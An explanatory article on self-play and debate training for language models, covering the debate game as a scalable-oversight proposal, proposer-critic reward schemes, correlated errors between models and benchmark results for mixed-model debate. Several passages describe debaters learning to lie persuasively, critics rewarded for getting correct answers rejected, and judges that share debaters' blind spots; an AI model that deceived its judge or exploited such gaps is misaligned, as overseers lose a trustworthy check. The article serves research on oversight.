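# Differently fine-tuned players in self-play and debate training

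## What is trained when models play or debate against each other, and what can differ between the players?

In self-play and debate training, the reward for a language model's output depends on what another model does. In self-play, the other model is the same model, an earlier version of it, or a copy that trains alongside it. In debate training, two models argue before a judge, either a person or another model, whose verdict determines their rewards. Self-play became popular through AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for Go and other board games, and researchers have since applied it to language models. Debate training began in 2018 as an AI safety proposal for supervising systems that know more than the people who check them.

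In the simplest setup, both players are copies of one model. Developers can also make the players differ by fine-tuning one model in several ways, giving each player its own role, or keeping each player close to a different reference model. Whether this is worth doing depends on what the developer wants from the difference. It may help a group of models answer questions, it may help the players learn, and it may or may not last through training. People often conflate these, but a difference can improve a group's answers without helping its members learn, or help for the first fifty updates and then disappear.

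### Policies, rewards and anchors

A language model is a large set of numbers, its weights, which turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model writes by drawing one token after another. Its weights and prompt together define a probability distribution over whole outputs, called the policy, so one set of weights with two prompts gives two policies. A player is a model, or a model in one role, with its own reward. The base model is the model all the players start from. It may come straight from pretraining or already be tuned to follow instructions.

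Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example texts. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own outputs, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the ones that scored well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) contrasts this with the textbook setting, where an agent takes many small actions and each one changes its surroundings. For a language model, the prompt is the situation, and the complete answer usually counts as a single action with a single reward, so an episode consists of one prompt and one answer. Debates have longer episodes because one player's output becomes part of the next player's prompt.

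The textbook agent also starts from random behaviour, whereas a language model already has many abilities before reinforcement learning begins, and its reward is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. Optimising too hard for that reward ruins the model. Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematics that reads well but ends in badly wrong answers. The usual remedy is a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are equal. The player generates text, and the trainer compares each token's probability under the player's policy with its probability under a stored reference model, then subtracts an amount from the reward based on the gap. The penalty is large when the player gives high probability to text that the reference model would rarely write, and a coefficient sets its strength.

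The stored reference is the player's anchor, usually the instruction-tuned model from which training started but sometimes a later checkpoint (a saved set of weights). Drift is the movement of a player's policy away from its starting point or its anchor. Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback as of 2026 include the penalty for drifting from the anchor, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent training runs that omitted it, including GLM-4.5's. A player in a training game may therefore have no anchor.

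Keeping a full set of weights for every player takes a lot of memory, and most of the designs below avoid this with adapters. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a frozen base model. The standard kind comes from *LoRA* (2021), which freezes each large weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, training only those two. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds 131,072, less than one per cent as many. Several players can therefore share one base in memory. *OpenTinker* (Zhu and You, 2026) describes infrastructure that does this for many agents at once and keeps each adapter's updates and checkpoints separate. In *NeuroMAS* (2026), a new player starts with an inactive adapter, so it behaves exactly like the frozen base on the same input until reward-based training changes it.

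### Self-play and the debate game

In Go, both players have the same task, but in self-play between language models they often have different ones. The term "self-play" is also used more broadly for language models. *Search Self-play* (2025) uses it for one model that plays different roles and learns from the outcomes, while *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) also includes "co-evolving counterparts", which need not be the same model. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one set of weights plays both a challenger that sets tasks and a solver that answers them. The trainer adds the two losses into a single update and uses one reference model, copied from the initial model. *SPADE* (2026) describes R-Zero as also starting a challenger and a solver from one base model but optimising them independently, so the two are the same model only until the first update.

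Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the debate game for questions that a person cannot answer, or even check, alone. It goes like this:

1. Both players see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The players take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things.
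5. One player's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and each player learns to maximise its chance of winning.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each reply attacks the last one, so the debate follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments, without covering beaches or the weather, and the judge only has to decide the final point. In theory, if the judge is a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm and both sides play perfectly, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class solvable with a moderate amount of memory however long the computation takes. A judge who checks one proposed answer reaches only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify.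 Irving and colleagues treat this result as an analogy and do not expect real training to achieve it.

For people and language models, the proposal depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a liar loses to a competent opponent, and each player's best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly. Neither player has to defend a falsehood, because the players choose their own answers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether the claim holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) formally defined the game and defined its error as the distance between the debate's outcome and the true answer.

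The one experiment in the 2018 paper trained a judge but no debaters. Two search programs saw a handwritten digit. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, an image classifier. With six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen in the debate, the honest program won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if the liar could change it during the game. The programs ran ten thousand trial playouts per move with full access to the judge, so the results are evidence about what the game rewards under strong play, but not about whether debaters would learn to play that way through training.

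Irving and colleagues wanted both debaters to have the same weights because this is an easy way to match their strength. If one debater is much stronger, it may tell lies that the other cannot refute. Even with the same weights, one debater speaks first, which can be an advantage or a handicap. The researchers also worried about a cycle in which both debaters become honest and lose the skill of exposing lies for lack of practice, so that one can go back to lying and win for a while. Training against opponents from earlier stages can sometimes prevent this, but it isn't guaranteed to.

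All of this concerns training. Once training is over, a player can answer the question and stop at step 2. Much of the literature on "debate" between language models is about debate at inference. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had three copies of ChatGPT answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. The method needs only prompts and changes no weights. On arithmetic problems, a single copy got 67.0% right, a majority vote among copies 69.0%, and the debate 81.8%. However, every debater answers at least twice, while a vote needs only one answer from each copy. A budget-matched comparison, in which every method may generate the same amount of text or the same number of samples, would remove that advantage. Du and colleagues also suggest using the debated answers as training data.

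*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trains debaters by having two copies of a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B defend opposite answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, is given only the passages the debaters quote. The reward for a speech is the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate. Training compares two speeches for the same side and shifts the debater towards the better one, while a coefficient limits how far it moves from a reference policy. In the control condition, called consultancy, one player learns to persuade the judge without an opponent. Unlike in the 2018 game, the experimenters assign the sides, so one debater always has the wrong answer. The judge's accuracy improved by four percentage points, but this set-up can't show whether the players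 propose better answers.

### One episode, from question to weight update

In a proposer-critic game, the proposer offers an answer, the critic looks for faults in it, and the judge accepts or rejects the answer.

Take the question of how many positive whole numbers divide 360. The proposer factorises 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5, multiplies the exponents and answers 6. The critic's prompt now contains the question and this answer. The critic writes that 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 all divide 360, which makes seven already. The judge has no answer key but can check that much, and rejects the proposal. The proposer receives −1 and the critic +1. (The correct answer is 24: add one to each exponent, then multiply.)

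A single episode gives a noisy signal, so the trainer plays the same question several times with fresh sampling. If the proposer wins three games out of eight, its average reward is −0.25. The trainer scores each answer by subtracting that average from its reward, so a winning answer scores +1.25 and a losing one −0.75. The critic's average is +0.25, so its winning critiques score +0.75 and its losing ones −1.25. These scores are called advantages. The update makes the tokens in outputs with positive advantages more probable and those in the other outputs less probable, while the KL penalty, if there is one, pulls towards the anchor. This is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which several of the systems here use in some form. If the proposer wins or loses all eight games, every advantage is zero, and the question has no effect on either player apart from any KL penalty.

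Researchers with an answer key can also measure proposer accuracy, or how many of the proposer's answers are correct. The reward doesn't depend on this measure, so a critic still gets +1 for persuading the judge to reject a correct answer.

If the proposer and critic share one set of weights, training either one changes both. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes the problem this causes in a team of agents that share a reward. With one adapter, the agents all remain copies of one policy, and conflicting updates from different roles average out. The paper's remedy is to give each agent a private adapter that learns only from that agent's decisions, with a KL penalty towards a reference policy.

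### What can differ between two players

Roughly from weakest to strongest, two players can differ in:

- the sampling seed, that is, the random draws that pick each token;
- the prompt or persona, such as an instruction to be cautious for one player and bold for the other;
- the role, which brings its own place in the order of play and usually its own reward;
- the training data, if one player practises on algebra and the other on geometry, or each learns from its own past answers;
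- the starting weights, if the players enter the game as different fine-tunes of one base;
- the anchor, if each player's KL penalty refers to a different model;
- whether the weights change at all, since one player can stay frozen while the other learns (an opponent from an earlier checkpoint is a case of this);
- the base model, with its own architecture, pretraining data and blind spots.

Players that differ only in seed, prompt or role are identical copies, because they have the same weights. Differences in weights, training data, anchors or base models make players heterogeneous. These categories only loosely rank how different the players will become, since over a long training run, a role with its own reward may push two separately trained players further apart than a slight difference in starting weights would.

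Most of these differences last only while something maintains them. Sampling is fresh in every episode, but two seeds will usually give the same answer if the policy puts nearly all its probability on one. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, the frozen base model already concentrated on one "safe" action before any training. A prompt lasts because the developer inserts it each time, but if the judge rewards the same behaviour under both personas, shared weights can learn to respond to both in the same way.

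The rules of the game keep the players' roles different. As long as the critic is rewarded for finding faults and the proposer for having its proposals accepted, each update pushes them towards different behaviour, although these pushes partly cancel if the players share weights. Training the players on separate data throughout also keeps pushing them apart, but a single round of different fine-tuning beforehand only gives them different starting weights. The players can keep that difference only if their weights are stored separately, for example in two adapters. Even then it may not last, because two players with the same task, judge and reward may well end up much the same.

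An anchor pulls a player towards a reference model at every update, as long as its coefficient stays above zero and the reference model stays fixed. If the trainer keeps replacing the reference model with the player's latest checkpoint, the anchor moves with the player. A shared anchor counteracts differences in the players' starting weights because it pulls both players towards the same policy.

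Two players' weights stay different without further intervention only if one player is frozen or the players use different base models. A frozen player's weights don't change, and ordinary training won't turn one base model into another. But two different base models trained with the same judge can still come to write alike if the judge rewards one style of answer.

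## Why might two copies of one model make poor opponents?

Two copies of one model may have too little to disagree about. In 2026, researchers training one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to debate competition mathematics tried a format in which each debater proposed its own solution, as in the original debate game. The two debaters often proposed essentially the same solution. They then agreed if the rules allowed it, and otherwise argued over superficial or irrelevant details. The researchers got more real disagreement from a proposer and a critic, whose roles require them to differ, and used that format for their main training runs.

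Two copies of one model behave roughly like two draws from a single policy. If the policy gives 90% of its probability to one final answer, both copies will give that answer 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), whether or not it is right.

Two players can also agree because both are right. In the game that Irving and colleagues described, two perfect players would both give the true answer. Different models also often agree on easy questions. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies solve MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. All four gave the same answer on 85% of them, and that answer was right 99.5% of the time. Replacing a copy with a different model would add little debate on such questions. Copies make poor opponents on the questions a model gets wrong, because its copy is likely to make the same mistake and so unlikely to object.

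### What a second opinion adds

Suppose three voters each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such voters the figure is 83.7%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows, which is the Condorcet jury theorem (1785). Three identical voters always give the same answer, so their majority is still right only 70% of the time. Independence only helps voters who are better than chance. If each of three independent voters is right 40% of the time, their majority is right just 35.2% of the time.

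Copies of a language model are rarely identical in this strict sense, because each one samples its own text. How much a vote among them adds depends on how the model's 70% accuracy is spread across questions. If the model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, its copies behave like independent voters, and their vote is right 78.4% of the time. If it always gets the same 70% of questions right and the other 30% wrong, the vote adds nothing. Real models fall between these two cases.

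Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact formula for numerical guesses made by averaging the outputs of a group of neural networks. They started by noting that a million identical networks hold no more information than one.

Call the truth y, one member's guess f, and the mean of all the guesses m. The member's error splits into two parts:

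f − y = (f − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(f − y)² = (f − m)² + 2(f − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Now average this over all the members. The middle term disappears, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. On the left is the members' average squared error. On the right are their average squared distance from the mean, which measures how much they disagree, and the squared error of the group. Rearranged:

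group error = average error − disagreement

If the true value is 10 and two guesses are 8 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The mean guess is 11, and each guess is 3 away from it, so the disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from the mean, is 9. The group's error is the squared error of the mean guess, (11 − 10)² = 1, which equals the average error minus the disagreement, 10 − 9. Guesses of 12 and 14 have the same average error, 10, but a disagreement of only 1, so the group's error is 9. The first pair does better because its errors fall on opposite sides of the true value.

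The group's error can never exceed its members' average error, because disagreement cannot be negative, but it can exceed the best member's error. If the correct answer is 10 and the guesses are 8 and 20, the disagreement rises to 36 but the average error rises to 52. The group's error is then 16, four times the error of the guess of 8. *LoMETab* (2026), a paper on groups of networks for tabular data, states that more disagreement lowers the group's error only if it outweighs the rise in average error.

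Krogh and Vedelsby wanted their networks to disagree, so they withheld different training examples from each of five networks. When each network trained without 40 of the 200 examples, the group's error was about the same as when every network trained on all 200. In other set-ups, withholding examples could raise or lower the error. Fine-tuning language models on different data to make them differ may have the same problem, because each model could lose about as much accuracy as the group gains from the disagreement.

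This version of the formula also holds only for squared error, as *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) points out. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies a later generalisation, which covers other ways of scoring probability forecasts, to groups of AI forecasters. But forecasts are numbers that can be averaged, and most answers in a debate are not. If one model answers Alaska and another answers Bali, someone has to choose between them, or the models have to persuade each other.

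### Echo chambers

In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu (2024) analysed the kind of inference-time debate that Du and colleagues introduced, for the case where the models are alike. They assume that a model first infers an underlying idea (a "concept") from the question and the replies in its prompt, then writes its answer from that concept. Each concept's weight is its weight without the replies, multiplied by the probability of every reply under that concept.

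If a typical reply is twice as probable under idea A as under idea B, one reply doubles the odds of A, and ten replies multiply them by 1,024. Ten copies of one model can produce ten such replies from the same bias, yet each reply counts as separate evidence.

From this model, Estornell and Liu derive three results:

- With identical models, the chance that another round changes the most likely idea goes to zero as the number of models grows.
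- If enough replies share one idea, that idea alone determines the next answer. The dissenting replies, and even the question, stop mattering.
- If some of the models share a misconception, the expected accuracy of the final answers falls as more models share it. A misconception here means that, for most questions of some kind, the model gives a wrong idea more credit than the right one.

The first two results are limits for very large groups, so they settle little about a debate between two players. Estornell and Liu's experiments give some idea of what happens in smaller groups. Each model saw eleven replies, and the more of them gave a particular answer, the more likely the model was to repeat it. On three of four benchmarks, debate also improved less on a single model when the first replies were more alike. The exception was arithmetic, where their measure of similarity works poorly because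 it rates any two calculations as similar.

However, copies did correct each other. Debate raised the accuracy of six copies of GPT-3.5 from 53% to 88% on arithmetic, and that of six copies of Llama 3 8B from 67% to 70% on school-level exam questions. The comparison was not budget-matched, so a plain vote might have produced some of the gain. Still, a copy that makes a random slip can evidently learn of it from the others. The echo chamber is a problem for errors that most of the copies make. Estornell and Liu reduced it by deleting near-duplicate replies between rounds. Combining this with a relevance filter and a step that refutes misconceptions raised the GPT-3.5 team's accuracy on the exam questions from 74% to 79%.

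### How far do language models share their errors?

Different models share many errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On the one with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% that random choice would give. On the one with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%.

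On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the overlap in two models' errors, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. More accurate models shared more of their errors even when they had different developers and architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

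Other researchers report an error correlation, which is 1 if two models fail on exactly the same questions and 0 if their failures are unrelated. Liu measured it for repeated samples from one model, for Qwen models of different sizes, and for models from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families (groups of related models from one developer) judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops.

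| Error correlation | One model, resampled | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Kohli | not measured | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | not measured | 0.53 | 0.34 |

A standard formula from survey statistics converts these figures into a number of effective votes. For n voters with an average correlation of ρ, that number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% for independent judges of the same quality.

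Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer and deliberately included questions on which they disagreed, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable minority readings. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they still outperformed each individual judge. In the same study, adding a new prompt for the same model family helped little compared with adding a new family, which suggests that giving two copies different personas may not make their errors differ much.

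How much the shared errors matter depends on the subject. In Liu's tests, the different models were never unanimously wrong on AIME, a contest for strong secondary-school mathematicians, but they were unanimously wrong on 3.0% of graduate-level science questions and 14.3% of a broad knowledge test with ten options per question. Many of the science errors came from a convention that every model applied, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a vote among different models beat a vote among equally many samples of one model by at least 12.5 percentage points, even when Liu matched the models' accuracy. Matching accuracy separates the effect of using different models from the effect of adding a stronger one, though 30 problems is a small test.

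None of these measurements directly compares two fine-tunes of one base model. Liu's Qwen models differed in size, so two fine-tunes of a single Qwen model probably have a correlation above 0.52, but below the 0.68 for one model resampled. The closest case in Kim and colleagues' data is a Llama model for text and images that was built on a text-only Llama model. When it and a closely related text-only model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Models fine-tuned on very different data could agree less often on wrong answers, but these measurements don't show how much less.

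Shared errors also make a copy a poor checker. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that the more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong solutions. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own work and most from using a checker from another model family.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and found that their preference for their own answers over other models' answers was stronger when the answers were wrong. A general liking for text in their own style would not fully explain this. Debate training rewards a critic for finding faults, so the critic may learn to be less lenient, but it will still struggle to explain an error that its weights give it no means of recognising.

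### When does disagreement help?

Suppose two debaters are each right 70% of the time and a judge chooses between their answers. If both are right, any choice is right, and if both are wrong, none is. The judge can affect the result only when exactly one debater is right. With independent errors this happens on 42% of questions (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and an error correlation of ρ reduces it to 0.42 × (1 − ρ). If the judge picks the right side of these disputes with probability j, the chosen answer is right with probability

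0.70 + 0.42 × (1 − ρ) × (j − 0.5)

The gain is therefore how often exactly one debater is right, multiplied by the judge's advantage over a coin toss. If either is zero, the debate adds nothing. The table illustrates this with Liu's correlations.

| Accuracy of the chosen answer | Judge right in 50% of disputes | 65% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical debaters (ρ = 1) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| One model, resampled (0.68) | 70% | 72.0% | 74.0% |
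| Different families (0.47) | 70% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Independent errors (0) | 70% | 76.3% | 82.6% |

With a judge who is right in only 40% of disputes, accuracy falls as the debaters become more different, reaching 65.8% when they are independent. At the correlations Liu measured, improving the judge from 65% to 80% helps resampled copies more than replacing one of them with a model from another family.

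The same count matters for training, because a verdict can reward a player for being right only if the other player is wrong. Exactly one player is right in about 13% of debates at a correlation of 0.68, and in about 22% at 0.47. In the rest, unless the rules allow a draw, the judge has to pick a winner on some other ground, such as style or confidence. Training then reinforces whatever won, so arguments over trivial points do harm as well as waste computation.

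Evidence from actual debates suggests that the judge matters too. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested strong debaters with weaker judges on code, logic and mathematics, and found that debate beat consultancy when the judge was capable enough. The judge's blind spots can also affect the result. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal raise the related possibility that a critic from the judge's own model family may miss the same errors as the judge, which they planned to test. Using two debaters with different blind spots would then help little if the judge shared the blind spots of the debater who was wrong.

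### The case for copies

The main argument for using copies, given by Irving and colleagues, is that they are equally strong. If one debater usually wins whichever answer it defends, the verdict depends on the debater and is weak evidence about the answer. A mismatch also reduces the training signal, because one player more often wins every game on a question, and GRPO learns nothing from such sweeps. With eight games per question and evenly matched players, a sweep happens on fewer than one question in a hundred (2 in 256). If one player wins each game with 95% probability, it happens on about two thirds of them (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Voting has a similar weakness, since Liu found that a panel of very unequal models did not beat its strongest member.

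Players can be equal in skill without being copies. *Agon* (2026), a method that trains two models in competition, requires only that they be comparably strong and behave differently. Fine-tuning one base model in two ways could plausibly produce such a pair, because both players start with much the same abilities. The fine-tuning has to change how they approach a question without making either much worse at answering it.

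A copy also improves in step with its opponent. A frozen opponent falls behind, so the learner eventually gains very little from beating it. It is unclear how much this matters in debate. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) describes a test on ten programming questions, which strengthened a proposer by selecting the best of up to twenty attempts. When the proposer faced only the judge, its win rate rose and its accuracy fell. Adding a critic removed this effect, but strengthening the critic as well brought only small gains that were not statistically significant. Ten questions are too few to show that a fixed critic is enough, and the test did not change any weights.

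Using one set of weights for both players halves the memory needed to store them. For a model with 30 billion parameters at two bytes each, this saves 60 gigabytes. Full fine-tuning saves more, because the trainer also stores gradients and other running values for each weight. With adapters, most of the saving disappears.

The theory of zero-sum games also offers an argument for self-play. A player's regret is the gap between what it won over many rounds and what it would have won with the best single strategy in hindsight. If both players' average regret falls to zero as they learn, their strategies, averaged over all rounds, approach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A designer who can rely on this only has to show that honesty wins at the equilibrium, and can largely ignore how training gets there.

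The theory is hard to apply to language. The usual algorithms need more computation per round as the number of possible moves grows, and a statement of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, therefore study algorithms that avoid this computation by using an oracle, a stand-in for a capable AI agent. The guarantee also applies to the average of all the strategies used during training, but developers normally keep the final model, whose strategy may still be caught in a cycle like the one that worried Irving and colleagues.

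Two players whose regret falls to zero approach an equilibrium whether or not they are copies of one model. The advantage of copies is that a developer only needs to train one policy when the rules are the same for both sides, because such a game has an equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. A proposer-critic game lacks this symmetry, since its two roles call for different strategies even when one set of weights plays both.

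## Does mixing different models help when they debate without further training?

The easiest way to test whether different models debate better than copies of one model is to have existing models debate without further training. Most experiments of this kind use the format of Du and colleagues, in which the models (usually called agents) revise their answers after reading each other's. The team's final answer is the one most agents give. There is no judge, and in most formats the agents don't have to take opposing sides.

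Mixed teams have usually done much better than their weaker members, but they have rarely beaten a team of copies of their best member or a simple vote among the same models.

### Why another round of debate may not help

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gave a theoretical reason to expect little from debate among copies. In its model, as restated in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent keeps a tally of points for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability equal to its share of the points. After each round, the agent adds one point for every answer it saw, including its own.

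Suppose five agents each start with 6 points for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of their five answers will be right and two wrong. An agent that adds these to its tally has 9 points against 6, which is still 60%. In a single debate, five right answers would raise an agent's chance to 73% (11 points of 15), and one right answer with four wrong ones would lower it to 47% (7 of 15). But gains and losses cancel out on average, so an agent's expected chance of being right after another round is the same as its chance now. A process with this property is called a martingale, and the standard example is a gambler's money in a series of fair bets.

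The result assumes that all the agents start with the same tallies, see the same answers, give each answer equal weight and do nothing except count. The martingale property would no longer hold if an agent found a mistake in an argument and discounted the answer.

Using different models doesn't by itself change the team's expected average accuracy after debate. If two agents have ten points each, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 40%, then on average 1.2 of their two answers are right. After one round, the stronger agent's expected chance of being right falls to 76.7% and the weaker agent's rises to 43.3%, so their average stays at 60%. The expected average rises only if the stronger agent is harder to sway, for instance because it starts with a larger tally. It falls if the weaker agent is harder to sway.

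In a related result, Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected chance of being right rises from round to round if agents state how sure they are, give more weight to confident answers, and are right more often when they are confident. Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train theirs to report confidence accurately and to use other agents' reports.

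In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend the model to agents that can judge arguments. Besides counting answers, each agent examines the reasoning and adds its own points, which they call private critique. In the example with five agents, suppose each adds five points. If an agent's judgement is no better than its current belief, three of the five go to the right answer, and the chance of that answer stays at 60%. If four go to the right answer, its expected tally is 13 points out of 20, or 65%. The same one-point advantage in the next round adds only another 3.3 percentage points, because the total tally is larger. The benefit of debate depends on how well agents recognise good reasoning, and it shrinks with each round.

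Real agents seem to have some of this ability. Liu and colleagues ran one round of debate on four mathematics tests, using five copies of a small Qwen model that had only learned to solve problems alone. On average, 5.3% of the agents' answers changed from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong. Individual accuracy therefore rose by 2.0 points, which wouldn't happen on average if the agents were only counting. But the accuracy of the team's majority vote rose by just 0.1 points, from 52.8% to 52.9%. The majority had probably already outvoted many of the errors that the agents corrected. Debate also makes the agents' answers more alike, so voting adds less than it did before.

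### Do more varied first answers help?

Zhu and colleagues accept the martingale result for copies, but argue that a debate can start from a better position. They sample ten answers from one model and start the debate with five of them, chosen to include as many different final answers as possible. The debate then runs as usual. They hope that at least one agent will start with the right answer.

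Their proof assumes that a team with more distinct first answers is at least as likely to finish with the right one, which isn't always true. Suppose six of the ten sampled answers are right and the other four are wrong in four different ways. The procedure picks one right answer and four wrong ones, so the share of right answers drops from 60% to 20%. The procedure looks better if nine samples share a mistake and one is right, because it always includes the right answer, while a random choice of five would include it only half the time. But only one of the five agents then starts with the right answer, and that answer will usually lose unless the agents can tell that its reasoning is better.

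In the experiments, the procedure raised the share of questions on which at least one first answer was right from 79.2% to 91.0% with Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 74.2% to 90.3% with Llama 3.1 8B. Final accuracy changed much less. The procedure scored higher than a vote among five ordinary answers in 11 of 16 comparisons. On commonsense questions, for example, Qwen scored 83.6% with the procedure and 80.8% with the vote. On the full MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, both models scored about two points lower with the procedure than with the vote.

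This comparison also favours the new procedure, which samples ten answers and then debates for several rounds. A vote among all ten would have been a fairer baseline. In ordinary debates, the correlation between the variety of first answers and the improvement from debate was only 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama. With 26,624 data points, such small correlations can be statistically significant even though they explain less than half a per cent of the variation.

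A team can easily lose a right answer that one of its members already has. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran three rounds of debate in teams of ten copies of the same model. One of their tests was GSM-Hard, a set of math word problems with unusually large numbers. With Ministral 3 8B, at least one agent had the right answer on 53.0% of these problems, but the team's vote was right on only 20.7%. Agents that had the right answer gave it up 70% of the time after reading the others' answers. Teams of Qwen 2.5 7B lost far fewer right answers, with at least one agent right on 64.5% of the problems and the vote right on 58.8%.

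The gap was also large on multiple-choice questions, but it's harder to interpret there. If ten agents each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time, so a team can produce a right answer without any agent knowing it.

### What should a mixed team have to beat?

In Bertalanič and Fortuna's results for Qwen on GSM-Hard, the apparent benefit of debate depends heavily on the baseline. A single answer was right 25.6% of the time, while a team was right 58.8% of the time after debating. However, ten copies that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's, and then voted, reached 61.0%. Copies that read solutions to unrelated problems before revising reached 63.2%. Most of the improvement over a single answer evidently came from revising and voting, and the debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the solitary revision.

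Debate was handicapped in this experiment because each agent saw only a shortened version of the others' reasoning, about 140 tokens long, which may have made it hard to find the error in a peer's solution. Even so, beating one agent's single answer is not enough to show that mixing models helped. Useful comparisons are a team of copies of the mixed team's best member, and a vote among the same models with the same number of answers.

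*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared mixed teams with teams of copies of one model. The teams were drawn from a pool of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and debated in three formats. In standard debate, the agents exchange answers freely. In adversarial debate, one agent must contradict the other. In the third format, each agent must use a different method of reasoning, such as writing a program or working step by step. The text tests covered mathematics, general knowledge and medicine, and the image tests covered perception, reasoning and mathematics.

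| Average accuracy (%) | Worst uniform team | Mixed team | Best uniform team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard debate, text | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Adversarial debate, text | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| Different methods, text | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Standard debate, images | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Adversarial debate, images | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| Different methods, images | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 |

The mixed team beat the best uniform team once, tied once and lost four times. It usually scored much closer to the best team than to the worst, so a developer who doesn't know which model is best could reasonably mix them. On the image tests, picking the wrong model for a uniform team could lower the score by more than 30 points in standard debate. A developer who can test the models first would usually do at least as well with copies of the best one.

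The small differences in this table are not reliable, because the figures for the best uniform teams don't always match the same paper's main results. In those results, a uniform team of Qwen2.5-VL-7B averages 49.5% in adversarial debate on the same three image tests. Using that figure would reduce the mixed team's one win from 3.6 points to 0.1. Using the main results for the other comparisons would turn the tie in standard debate into a win of 0.7 points and increase the mixed team's narrow loss on text with different methods to 4.3 points.

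Li and colleagues' results for uniform teams are also relevant to debate training, where players usually have opposing interests. Copies of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 38.2% on the text tests when they debated as adversaries, compared with 51.0% for a single direct answer. The stronger Qwen 2.5 14B lost only 1.7 points. These results suggest that telling a weak model to disagree can make it abandon good answers. However, none of these agents had practised arguing against another, so the results don't predict what trained opponents would do.

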